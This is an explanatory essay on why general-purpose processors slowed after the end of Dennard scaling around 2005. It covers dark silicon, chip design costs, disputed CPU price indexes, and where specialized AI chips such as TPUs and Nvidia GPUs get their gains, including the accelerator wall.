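# Market size and the economics of specialized chips after the end of Dennard scaling

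## How chips got faster until about 2005, and what changed

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries millions or billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches that store and process information. General-purpose processors, like the main one in a laptop, run almost any program reasonably well. Specialized processors do a narrower range of calculations faster or with less energy, and the best known today do the arithmetic for artificial intelligence. These AI chips have improved fast while improvement in general-purpose processors has slowed. Would they keep improving if AI developers stopped buying them?

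The processor designer David Patterson expected machine-learning chips to improve faster than even the most optimistic early forecasts for computing, according to O'Reilly's notice of a 2018 talk he gave. He reasoned that standard processors had run out of easy gains, and that machine-learning researchers, whose demand for computation was growing tenfold a year, wanted the fastest computers anyone could build. The physical explanation for the slowdown in standard processors starts with the heat that a transistor gives off.

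### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues published a paper, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints, on what happens when every dimension of a transistor shrinks by the same factor. They found that if the voltage shrinks too, a chip can hold more transistors and run them faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this rule Dennard scaling. It follows from the formula for the power that a switching circuit draws:

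power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the amount of charge a transistor and its wiring hold per volt. Each time the transistor switches, they charge or discharge, which uses energy proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Frequency, or clock rate, is the number of times per second the transistor can switch. Because the formula squares the voltage, a small cut in voltage produces a proportionally larger cut in power.

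Under Dennard scaling, each new process node (a generation of manufacturing technology) usually shrinks a transistor's dimensions and voltage to 0.7 of their old values. The transistor then covers about half the area, so twice as many fit in a square millimetre. Its capacitance also falls to 0.7 of the old value, and it switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Switching power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times clock frequency, so each transistor draws 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or just under half, of its old power. With twice as many transistors, the power per square millimetre stays about the same. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) adds that the bigger, faster chip cost no more to make than the old one.

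Real chips never followed the rule exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that manufacturers held the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations, until the mid-1990s, and then began to lower it in step with transistor size. Designers meanwhile roughly doubled the clock rate each generation, partly by splitting each instruction into shorter steps, while the rule alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.4. Power density rose about thirtyfold, so the industry had used up much of its room for extra heat before the rule failed. *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)* (Hennessy, 2019) reports that clock rates rose more than a thousandfold over 40 years, from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz.

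### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold it is off, but a little current still leaks through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the limit on lowering the threshold to the thermal motion of electrons, which sets a voltage scale that depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor.

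Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, write that lowering the threshold voltage by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold on a hot chip. This leaves very little room to lower the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues calculate a best threshold of about 180 millivolts for a 1-volt circuit at the 90-nanometre node. Scaling by another factor of 0.7 would lower that threshold by 55 millivolts and, by Dennard's figure, more than triple the leakage.

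A transistor switches slowly unless its supply voltage is well above its threshold voltage, so once the threshold could no longer fall, the supply voltage couldn't either. Dennard and colleagues judged that high-performance chips had reached this point at 90 nanometres, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering both voltages further would have raised total power for the same speed.

The table shows the effects of the same shrink with falling voltage and with fixed voltage. It follows the comparison that Goulding, Sampson and colleagues (2010) made in *GreenDroid* for a phone processor they were designing.

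| Effect of one shrink by 0.7 | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 |
| Share of chip that can run at full speed on the old power | all | half |

With the voltage fixed, power density doubles every generation. If the clock speed is also fixed, power density still grows by a factor of 1.4, because the same area holds twice as many transistors, each with 0.7 times the capacitance.

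Sources differ slightly on when Dennard scaling ended, because voltages leveled off gradually and at different nodes for different kinds of chip. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put the end in 2004 or 2005. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, say scaling slowed significantly in 2007 and faded to almost nothing by 2012. "About 2005" is a reasonable approximate date for when designers had to change course.

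### Dark silicon

Chipmakers then began putting several processors, called cores, on one chip and stopped pushing each of them to run faster. That kept more of the new transistors busy, but it did not remove the limit on power. Goulding and colleagues give the example of a chip made at 65 nanometres, with four cores running at 1.8 gigahertz. At 32 nanometres, two shrinks later, sixteen such cores fit on the chip. With the same power budget and voltage, it can run four cores at twice the old clock rate and leave twelve off, or run eight at the old rate and leave eight off. The industry mostly chose something like the second option. Engineers call the part of a chip that has to stay off "dark silicon".

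Dennard and colleagues had been more optimistic about the same two shrinks. They projected four times as many processors, each about 32% faster, with the same total power. Their projection differs because they let the voltage fall modestly, assuming manufacturers could control the small variations between transistors that make low voltages hard to use.

How much of a chip goes dark depends heavily on what one measures. Butler's course slides, *Dark Silicon* (2013), reproduce a page from a 2011 article on the GreenDroid project that reports a direct test. The researchers filled a 40-square-millimetre chip design with copies of a small arithmetic circuit to find how much of it could run at full speed on 3 watts. The share was 5% at 90 nanometres and 1.8% at 45 nanometres. It fell by a factor of 2.8 rather than the four expected from simple theory, partly because of one-off improvements in manufacturing.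 However, 3 watts is a phone's power budget, and a chip containing only arithmetic units, all running at full speed, is close to a worst case.

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, instead projected forward from data on 152 real processors, mostly for desktops and servers. They expected 21% of a fixed-size chip to be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. Later work suggests that such forecasts were too high. In *New Trends in Dark Silicon* (2015), Henkel, Khdr and colleagues point out that local overheating damages a chip, and that a cap on total power is only a crude way to prevent it. When they simulated a 100-core chip and capped its temperature instead, the dark share fell by about a third on average at 16 nanometres. Running the cores at a lower voltage and clock rate reduced it further. The power limit appears in all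 of these studies, but the exact share of dark silicon depends partly on design choices.

Until about 2005, area was the scarce resource on a chip, so a circuit that sat idle most of the time was wasteful. Power then became scarcer than area, which made idle circuits less of a waste. Hardavellas (2012) proposed covering chips with many specialized cores and switching on only those that suit the current job, so that the unpowered, or "dark", parts would be useful for other jobs. Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) doubted this approach in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, because custom cores take more design effort and are harder to program.

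### Moore's law is a separate claim

People often confuse Dennard scaling with Moore's law, which concerns only the number of transistors on a chip, not their speed or power. Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that this number would double every year, and in 1975 he revised the prediction to every two years.

Each new node continued to give designers more transistors after 2005, though accounts differ on how quickly the number grew. *Power challenges may end the multicore era* describes transistor counts as still rising at the traditional rate, while the speed and energy efficiency of each transistor improved far more slowly. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that growth began to fall behind Moore's law around 2000, and that by 2018 chips had roughly one-fifteenth as many transistors as the law predicted, a gap of about four doublings.

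The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip that kept gaining transistors would eventually have melted. This is true of a chip with everything running at full speed, but designers avoided the problem by slowing the clock and leaving parts of the chip off. Since 2005, they have had more and more transistors to use but nearly the same amount of power, which favours circuits that do more work per unit of energy.

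### From the CPU to the ASIC

Such circuits gain efficiency by giving up flexibility, and the common kinds of processor can be roughly ranked by how much they give up.

The central processing unit, or CPU, is the standard general-purpose processor. It reads a list of instructions from memory and carries them out, so a new task needs only a new list. Operators of ENIAC, an early computer finished in 1946 and used mostly to compute artillery tables, had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different calculation. Because a CPU is built to run many different programs, it uses much of its area and energy to fetch instructions, predict which ones come next and keep data nearby in case the program needs it.

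A graphics processing unit, or GPU, carries out the same operation on many pieces of data at once. In Thompson and Spanuth's comparison of typical examples, the GPU's clock runs at about a third of the CPU's rate, but the GPU does around 100 times as many calculations in parallel in each tick. It can also move five to ten times as much data to and from memory, though with much longer delays before the data arrive. GPUs therefore suit long, predictable, repetitive work such as drawing images or training neural networks, while CPUs are faster on tasks that must be done one step at a time.

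A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose hardware itself can be reprogrammed. The manufacturer sells a grid of small logic blocks, and the buyer connects them into a circuit for one particular calculation and can change the connections later. The adjustable wiring takes up space and slows the signals, so the same circuit runs faster and uses less energy when a manufacturer fixes it permanently in silicon. Hennessy and Patterson mention that Microsoft put FPGAs in its data centres and tailored them to neural networks.

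An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is permanently built for one application, such as mining Bitcoin. It does the most work per unit of energy, but it becomes almost worthless if the application changes.

The order is only approximate, since GPUs and FPGAs give up different kinds of flexibility and people use "ASIC" loosely. Many engineers call Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for neural networks, an ASIC. Hennessy and Patterson class it with GPUs as a "domain-specific architecture", a processor that remains programmable within one field, and reserve "ASIC" for chips with a single function and code that rarely changes. The distinction matters economically because a chip that serves a whole field has more potential buyers than one that serves a single program.

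### Who pays for a design

The number of buyers matters because most of the cost of a new design comes before the first sale. The fixed design cost, which engineers call non-recurring engineering cost or NRE, covers the designers' salaries, their software, the test chips and the masks, which are the patterned plates that print each layer of the circuit. It is the same whether the firm then makes a thousand chips or a hundred million. The cost per unit covers the silicon, the processing, the packaging and the testing of each chip. Putting the two together:

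average cost per chip = fixed design cost ÷ number of chips + cost per unit

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a chip costs $20 million to design and $50 per unit to make. Including the design cost, each chip costs $2,050 if 10,000 are made and $70 if a million are.

Usually one company designs a chip and another manufactures it. A design firm such as Nvidia decides what the chip will do, lays out its circuits, checks them in simulation and sends the finished files to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry makes the masks, prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, and charges for each wafer. The design firm therefore pays the fixed cost of its own chip, while the foundry pays the far larger cost of the factory and of developing each new process node, which it recovers from all its customers through the price of wafers. Intel has traditionally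 done both jobs. A design firm can also license parts of a chip from another company, as smartphone companies do with processor designs from Arm.

This division lets a small firm use the leading edge, the newest node in volume production, without owning a factory. It also spreads the cost of factories across chips with quite different purposes.

Before 2005, makers of specialized chips could also use the newest factories, but their chips seldom paid off. A design took years and a good deal of money, while general-purpose chips kept getting faster thanks to Dennard scaling and a mass market. A specialized chip might be much faster at first, but within a few years an ordinary CPU would match it at a lower price and also run the rest of the buyer's software. A post by Cadence, which sells chip-design software, describes this as a constant threat to novel designs. Thompson and Spanuth find that,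 graphics chips aside, buyers adopted specialized processors mainly where extra speed was unusually valuable to them, as in military equipment. The maker of a specialized chip could move it to the newer node to make it faster than CPUs again, but that meant paying much of the fixed design cost again, and few makers had enough customers to do so.

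## How far general-purpose processors have slowed

When CPUs improve more slowly, a specialized chip keeps its lead longer and its design cost is easier to recover. Economists and engineers broadly agree that CPUs have gained speed more slowly since about 2005. They disagree about what happened to the price of a given amount of computing, and one careful study found that this price kept falling as fast as ever.

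### Speed

The standard speed tests come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that sets test programs and publishes the scores its members submit. Its SPECint tests measure performance on work that relies on whole-number arithmetic, such as word processing. Thompson and Spanuth take their speed figures from a textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, which shows SPECint scores rising 52% a year between 1985 and 2005 and 22% a year afterwards. A tenfold improvement takes five and a half years at the earlier rate and between eleven and twelve years at the later one.

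In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) report a more gradual slowdown for desktop processors. Average SPEC scores rose 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004, and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. The last figure comes from a version of the test that runs several copies of a task at once, so it includes the gains from extra cores. With clock speeds nearly flat, the later gains came from extra cores and better core design.

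Growth of 22% a year still makes a processor about seven times as fast after a decade, so "stagnation" is too strong a word for this period. At 52% a year, it would have become 66 times as fast.

### The official price index

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used to publish a producer price index for microprocessors, which it tried to adjust for changes in quality. Thompson and Spanuth use this index for their main estimate of CPU progress. They say performance per dollar improved 48% a year in 2000–04, 29% in 2004–08 and 8% in 2008–13.

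These numbers are actually falls in price. Thompson and Spanuth's own chart labels them that way, and Byrne and colleagues also show the official index falling 48% a year in 2000–04. A fall in price and a rise in performance per dollar are different numbers. If the price of some amount of computing halves, a dollar buys twice as much of it, so a 50% fall is a 100% rise. In general:

rise in performance per dollar = 1 ÷ (1 − fall in price) − 1

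A 48% fall in price is a 92% rise in performance per dollar, a 29% fall is a 41% rise, and an 8% fall is a rise of just under 9%. Thompson and Spanuth instead treat each percentage fall as an equal percentage rise, and so calculate that ten years of progress would make computing 50 times better per dollar at the old rate and twice as good at the new one. The correct factors are nearly 700 and 2.3. The error weakens their argument, because it makes the slowdown look milder than the price index implies and understates how many chips a specialized design once had to sell to be worthwhile.

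### Why the index may have missed progress

Thompson and Spanuth mention only in an endnote that economists dispute the index because of how the Bureau handled new models. The Bureau used a matched-model method, which compares each chip's price with its price in the previous period and averages the changes.

Suppose a company sells just one chip, priced at $200, that scores 100 on a speed test. A year later it launches a chip that scores 150, also for $200. If it cuts the old chip's price to $133 at the same time, a matched-model index falls by 33%, which is correct because a point of performance used to cost $2 and now costs $1.33. But if the company keeps the old chip at $200, the index doesn't change, even though buyers of the new chip get 50% more performance for the same money. The following year the Bureau compares the new chip only with itself, so the improvement never enters the index.

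A hedonic index can capture it. The statistician pools the prices of many different chips over two years and runs a regression to estimate how much more buyers pay for a better chip and how much prices changed between the years for chips of equal quality. In the example, a hedonic index that covers only newly launched chips falls by 33%. If it also includes the old chip at its unchanged price, it falls by less.

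Byrne and colleagues found that Intel, the dominant maker of general-purpose processors, had largely stopped cutting the list prices of its chips after launch. Every desktop chip it launched in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20% of those launched in 2010–12 did. The researchers could not tell whether Intel had really stopped cutting prices or had started giving large customers discounts that its price lists left out. Either way, the list price of an old chip had become a poor guide to what people were paying, so they preferred an index that used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip and measured quality by SPEC score.

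The table gives their results as annual falls in price, with the equivalent rise in performance per dollar in brackets.

| Index | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, matched-model | 48% (92%) | 26% (35%) | 6% (6%) |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, early prices | 42% (72%) | 46% (85%) | 42% (72%) |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | 40% (67%) | 42% (72%) | 27% (37%) |
| Hedonic, technical features, early prices | 41% (69%) | 18% (22%) | 14% (16%) |

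Their preferred index, in the second row, shows no slowdown. If that is right, CPUs were still getting cheaper for their performance fast enough in 2013 to threaten most specialized chips, which would undermine the economic explanation for the move to specialization.

The slowdown reappears in the last row, where Byrne and colleagues described each chip by its clock speed, number of cores, memory and similar features instead of its test score. They rejected that version because it implied that chips had not improved between 2010 and 2013, even though SPEC scores were still rising. They thought clock speed, which had stopped growing, had too much influence on the result.

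### Objections to the 42% figure

The Bureau redid the work in response to the criticism. In *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors*, Sawyer and So (2018) rebuilt the preferred regression with their own data and found a similar price decline, 45% a year. They then ran all 512 regressions possible with nine measures of chip quality. The average decline was 14% a year, and no other combination of measures produced one as large as 45%. Most of the other combinations also explained more of the variation in chip prices.

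In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020), the economist Kenneth Flamm also concluded that the finding of no slowdown was most likely an artifact of variables missing from the regression. He argued that a chip's features affect what it costs to make as well as how fast it runs, so they belong in an equation for its price even if the test score measures performance perfectly.

In the regression results of Byrne and colleagues, a chip with a 1% higher SPEC score cost about 1% more in 2000–03 and 2% to 4% more in later years. Probably the chips with higher scores also had more cores and more memory, which the regression left out, so it attributed the whole difference in price to the score. Each later improvement in the score then counted as a very large improvement in quality, which made the quality-adjusted price seem to plunge.

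This also means that the 42% fall doesn't amount to 72% more performance per dollar, since that conversion works only when price rises in proportion to performance. In their other figures, SPEC scores rose 29% a year after 2004 and the average launch price of the tested chips fell 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, which together imply that performance per dollar rose about 45% a year. Even that may be too high, because the mix of tested chips changed. The average launch price of tested chips fell from $511 in 2000–04 to $210 in 2010–13, while that of untested chips fell only from $198 to $170.

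The 42% is also an average over four years of uneven falls. The yearly estimates imply a fall of about 64% between 2010 and 2011 and an average fall of about 32% in the other three years, with the smallest fall in the last year.

The Bureau's replacement method has the opposite weakness. Sawyer and So included an overall performance score in every regression, hoping to capture improvements that a list of features would miss, but they also included features such as cores and clock speed, which largely determine the score. In 18 of their 34 quarterly comparisons, a higher score went with a slightly lower price after controlling for the other features. An index built this way reflects little or no improvement when a chip does more work with the same number of cores at the same clock speed, and better core design was one of the main sources of progress after 2005. Prices therefore probably fell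 somewhat faster than their estimate of about 11% a year between 2009 and 2017. They concluded that the official index had understated the fall in prices, "but not dramatically so".

### One core or many

Much of the disagreement comes down to what a buyer gains from extra cores. Sawyer and So compare three Intel desktop chips:

| Chip | Cores | Price | SPEC speed score (one task) | SPEC rate score (many tasks) |
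|---|---|---|---|---|
| i3-6100 | 2 | $117 | 73 | 132 |
| i7-4790K | 4 | $339 | 71 | 183 |
| i7-5960X | 8 | $999 | 72 | 328 |

The three chips have practically equal speed scores, which measure how quickly a chip finishes one task. The rate score measures how much work a chip does when it runs many tasks at once. The most expensive chip's rate score is two and a half times that of the cheapest, but it costs eight and a half times as much.

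Byrne and colleagues used the speed score in their main results. When Sawyer and So replaced it with the rate score, the estimated price decline for 2009–13 shrank from 45% a year to 30%. With all nine measures of quality in the regression, it shrank to 9%. Byrne and colleagues, however, say they also tried the rate score and got results very similar to their original ones.

Extra cores don't help a program that must do one step after another, so for such a program the slowdown is severe. A data centre that answers thousands of separate requests can keep every core busy, so it still benefits from added cores. Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge in another endnote that the slowdown after 2005 fully affected only some applications. In earlier work that Byrne and colleagues cite, Thompson found that firms able to split their computing across cores had larger productivity gains than other firms.

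Specialized chips mostly suit work that can be split into parts and run in parallel. The programs that suffered most from the slowdown in CPUs are often the ones that a GPU or an ASIC can help least. For the tasks that specialized chips do compete for, they should be compared with many-core CPUs, which improved faster than the figures for a single program suggest.

### What buyers got for the same money

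A simpler way to measure progress is to hold the price fixed and see how performance changed. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives average scores for Intel's desktop chips on PassMark, a test that uses all of a chip's cores. Chips priced between $200 and $299 scored 3,484 on average at the start of 2009 and 11,221 at the end of 2019, an improvement of a little over 11% a year. Chips priced between $300 and $399 improved at almost exactly the same rate.

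This measure does not rely on a regression, and its result is close to Sawyer and So's estimate, which converts to a rise of about 12% a year. It covers only Intel's desktop chips, and its averages count every model on sale, including older ones that few people were buying. But if performance per dollar had been growing at 72% a year, the average score in each price band would have risen about ninefold by 2013, whereas it rose only threefold in almost eleven years.

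Adams and Sawyer also confirm Byrne and colleagues' finding that by the late 2010s Intel hardly ever changed the price of an existing chip, so a matched-model index would have shown almost no movement even if quality had changed. Their examples show that the improvements such an index missed were often modest. In 2015 Intel launched the i5-6400 for $182. Its replacement, launched in early 2017 at the same price, had the same number of cores and a clock about 11% faster in normal use and 6% faster at its peak. A 2013 replacement for an earlier chip had a 3% faster clock and a 15% lower power rating, and cost $3 less.

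Progress also slowed within the decade. Sawyer and So's quarterly figures imply that quality-adjusted prices fell about 18% a year from early 2009 to early 2013, but only about 4% a year from then until late 2017. They also quote a review on the hardware site AnandTech, which put the total performance gain between 2011 and 2015 at around 25%, or less than 6% a year. The estimate by Byrne and colleagues may be high partly because their data end in 2013 and include the last years of fairly rapid improvement.

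The timing fits the delays in Intel's manufacturing. Flamm reports that Intel introduced a new process node about every two years until 2014, but that the gap before the next one was approaching five years. He also finds that price declines slowed for memory chips and for the custom chips that foundries make. Specialized chips come from the same factories, so they lose some of the same gains when manufacturing improves more slowly.

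Less data is available after that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing its separate microprocessor index in March 2015 because the index no longer met the criteria for publication. The Bureau adopted hedonic methods for desktop processors in January 2018 and for server processors that July, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors*, but the results go into broader indexes that cover many kinds of chip. Thompson and Spanuth expected a second slowdown in CPUs between 2020 and 2025, as Moore's law ended. The price and benchmark series discussed here end by 2019, so they can't show whether it happened.

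The evidence of a slowdown is strongest for single programs, where annual gains in speed fell by more than half after 2005. For desktop chips with all their cores in use, performance per dollar probably grew 10% to 15% a year between 2009 and 2019, compared with 67% to 92% a year in 2000–04. The size of that drop is uncertain, but only a large error in the later figures could account for all of it. The evidence is weakest for servers. Sawyer and So thought that adjusting server and laptop chips in the same way would have shown a larger overall fall in prices, and a separate study of laptop chips, cited by Byrne and colleagues, found that prices fell 20% to 30% a year over roughly the decade to 2014. Progress may therefore have slowed less for CPUs in data centres, where most AI chips are now used, than for desktop CPUs.

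## Where the gains of specialized chips come from, and which can be repeated

A slowdown in CPU improvement helps the maker of a specialized chip only if the chip already has a large lead over CPUs, and the size of that lead depends on the calculation. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* lists four properties of a calculation that favour specialized hardware. Many of its steps can run at the same time (parallelism). The steps are stable and come in a predictable order (regularity). It accesses memory rarely for the amount of arithmetic it does (locality). Its answer is still good enough if the chip rounds the numbers (tolerance of low precision).

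Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, has all four properties, while a bank's transaction database has hardly any.

### What each property saves

To multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, or grids of numbers, a computer calculates each entry in the answer by multiplying a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and adding up the 1,000 products. The answer has a million entries, so this takes a billion multiplications and nearly as many additions.

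No entry depends on any other, so a GPU can work on thousands of them at once, and a chip with enough arithmetic units could compute all million together. Parallelism saves time but not energy, since a billion multiplications use the same energy whether they run simultaneously or one after another.

The other three properties save energy. Because power limits a modern chip's performance, a chip that uses less energy per calculation can also do more calculations per second. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gives the energy used by each operation in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly for chips made at 45 nanometres.

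Regularity cuts the cost of giving instructions. On one phone-type CPU, an instruction takes about 250 picojoules, while the 16-bit addition it orders takes 0.032. Nearly all the rest goes on fetching, decoding and predicting instructions. In matrix multiplication the order of the steps never changes, so one instruction can cover a whole block of arithmetic. A GPU's instructions are simpler than a CPU's, with a fixed overhead of about 30 picojoules, and Nvidia has spread that overhead over more and more operations:

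| GPU instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead as share of total | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 95% | 15.8 pJ |
| Four of each | 8 | 6 pJ | 83% | 4.5 pJ |
| Product of two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 pJ | 21% | 1.1 pJ |

Locality reduces the energy needed to move data. Reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules, reading it from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit takes 5, and multiplying it takes 3.7. A chip that read from the separate memory for every multiplication would use over 170 times as much energy on reading as on arithmetic. In the example, each input number is used in 1,000 multiplications, so fetching it once and keeping it nearby reduces the energy for reading the separate memory to 0.64 picojoules per multiplication.

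Low precision reduces the energy and chip area needed for the arithmetic itself. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. The same is true of binary digits, or bits. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. The 8-bit multiplier also takes up about a twelfth of the area, so more of them fit on a chip.

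In a bank's database, by contrast, customers make payments at unpredictable times, so a chip can't have the right records ready in advance. Each payment uses only a few records, once each. Balances must be exact to the cent, which rules out rounding, and payments from the same account must happen in order. The 2018 working-paper version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* gives the example of two $100 withdrawals from an account that holds $125. If a chip checks both at once, it finds enough money for each and approves both. Withdrawals from different accounts can run in parallel, but a CPU with many cores already does that well. Thompson and Spanuth thought databases had easily enough users to pay for a specialized chip, but an expert they interviewed knew of no widely used chip specialized for transactions.

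### How large the first jump is

The working paper also reproduces a list of speed-ups that Nvidia compiled for programs moved from CPUs to GPUs. A plasma physics program ran 5 times as fast, a quantum chemistry program 10 times, a simulator of biological molecules 34 times and an image-recognition network more than 35 times. Nvidia sells the GPUs and chose programs that suit them, so these speed-ups are larger than software in general would get, and most software can't run on a GPU.

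Google's first TPU, which the company described in 2017, was more specialized than a GPU. It multiplied matrices of 8-bit integers in a grid of arithmetic units that passed data directly from one to the next, which reduced memory accesses. *The Accelerator Wall*, a 2019 study by the Princeton engineers Fuchs and Wentzlaff, reports that the TPU ran neural networks with 80 times the energy efficiency of CPUs. Thompson and Spanuth cite another of Google's comparisons, that the gain in performance was equal to seven years of Moore's law, or about elevenfold with a doubling every two years. The two figures are compatible because one measures energy efficiency and the other performance.

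Specialized chips also have an energy advantage in supercomputers. Thompson and Spanuth found that calculations per watt improved almost five times as fast in machines with specialized processors as in machines with CPUs alone.

### The accelerator wall

A comparison with a CPU measures the jump from general to special hardware. It is a separate question whether the second and third versions of the special chip improve as much on the first. If they do, the cause may be better design or simply better transistors, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff tried to tell the two apart. They defined a measure called the specialization return:

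specialization return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors alone

Suppose a new chip is six times as fast as the old one, and its transistors alone would have made it four times as fast. The specialization return is then six divided by four, or 1.5. A return of 1 means the design uses its transistors as well as the old one did.

To estimate the transistors' share of the gains, Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Because makers of specialized chips often keep transistor counts secret, they fitted a curve that predicts the count from a chip's area and process node. They combined this with curves that predict how many of those transistors can be on at once within the chip's power limit, and with estimates of how fast and efficient a transistor is at each node. In their model, a large 5-nanometre chip of 800 square millimetres could do about 1,000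 times as much work per second as a small 45-nanometre chip of 25 square millimetres. A limit of 800 watts reduces this to about 300 times.

They then applied the model to four kinds of specialized chip:

| Task and type of chip | Total gain in speed | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, ASICs | 510 × (per area) | 1.7 |
| Video decoding, ASICs | 64 × | below 1 for the fastest chips |
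| Five game tests, GPUs | 4 to 6 × | 0.95 to 1.44 |
| Image-recognition networks, FPGAs | 9 × and 24 × | up to 6 |

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a puzzle by running one fixed formula over and over. Between late 2012 and mid-2016, the speed of their ASICs per unit of chip area rose 510-fold, and transistors account for a factor of 307. The specialization return, the gain that transistors don't explain, didn't improve in the last two years of that period. Because the formula never changes, designers had little left to discover once they had a good circuit for it. A later trick gave a one-time speedup of 20%.

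The fastest video decoder was 64 times as fast as the slowest. It had about 36 times as many transistors, and they were also faster, which together should have produced a larger gain. Energy efficiency improved 34-fold, also less than the transistors alone would have allowed.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also compared whole generations of GPU design. Nvidia's 16-nanometre Pascal design had about the same specialization return as its 65-nanometre Tesla design from several generations earlier. The first designs on a new node tended to use their transistors less effectively than the last designs on the old one, and later designs on the new node made up the loss.

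Neural networks were the exception. Researchers were still finding better ways to arrange the calculation, including a mathematical shortcut that needs fewer multiplications, and some designs used their hardware six times as effectively as the earliest ones. But the fastest designs showed no such improvement and gained speed by using more of the chip. In a summary for the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff described deep learning as a field where returns were still rising, though they expected those returns to level off as the field matured.

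The accelerator wall is the point where better design can no longer improve a specialized chip with a fixed number of transistors. There are only so many good ways to fit a calculation onto those transistors, and a designer can use each only once. A stable, simple, highly parallel task suits specialized hardware and repays the cost of a chip, but it also reaches the wall sooner, because engineers quickly find a nearly perfect design for it.

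A return of 1 can still reflect progress in design. Keeping 36 times as many transistors usefully busy takes new design work, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge, but their measure doesn't count that work. It also omits the initial gain from specialization when the comparison starts with a specialized chip. For its area, the best Bitcoin ASIC was about 600,000 times as fast as the CPU they used as a baseline, but only about 600 times as fast as the slowest ASIC. Moving from that CPU to the slowest ASIC therefore increased speed per unit area about 1,000-fold, and much of that gain came from specialization.

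The study's forecasts are weaker than its analysis of past gains. It assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last process node and extended past trends to it with two curves. The curves agree fairly well for graphics, giving a further gain in speed of 1.4 to 2.5 times, but for video decoding the range is 3 to 130 times. Manufacturers have since gone beyond 5 nanometres, so transistors have kept improving past the assumed limit. For neural networks, the study predicted a further gain of 2.1 to 3.4 times, but only for FPGAs, which are a poor guide to chips built specifically for AI.

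### Where a 5,000-fold gain came from

Nvidia's figures for its own AI chips give a very different impression. Dally's 2023 slides compare a 2012 GPU, the K20X, with the H100, which came out about ten years later. The K20X could do about 4 trillion operations per second and the H100 could do 4,000 trillion, so peak speed doubled every year on average. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with naming this trend after the company's founder. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extends the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion operations per second, and divides the gain into factors:

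| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (32 bits to 8, then 4) | 16 × | 32 × |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 × | 12.5 × |
| Newer process nodes | 2.5 × | 3 × |
| Skipping zeros | 2 × | 2 × |
| Two pieces of silicon in place of one | – | 2 × |
| All together | 1,000 × | about 5,000 × |

The complex instructions are the matrix operations described above. Skipping zeros (sparsity) works because a neural network can lose many of its connections without becoming less accurate. After training, engineers set two of every four weights (the numbers that a network learns) to zero, then train the network a little more to recover any lost accuracy. The chip then stores and multiplies only the other two. The B200 joins two pieces of silicon, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, into a single GPU.

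These are peak speeds for different kinds of work. The K20X figure is for 32-bit operations, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit operations and assumes that half of the weights are zeros. Excluding the gain from shorter numbers, the factors multiply to 150. Dally also reports a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, which implies that the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X. None of the factors includes price, and a chip with twice as much silicon costs more to make, so performance per dollar may have grown considerably more slowly than performance per chip.

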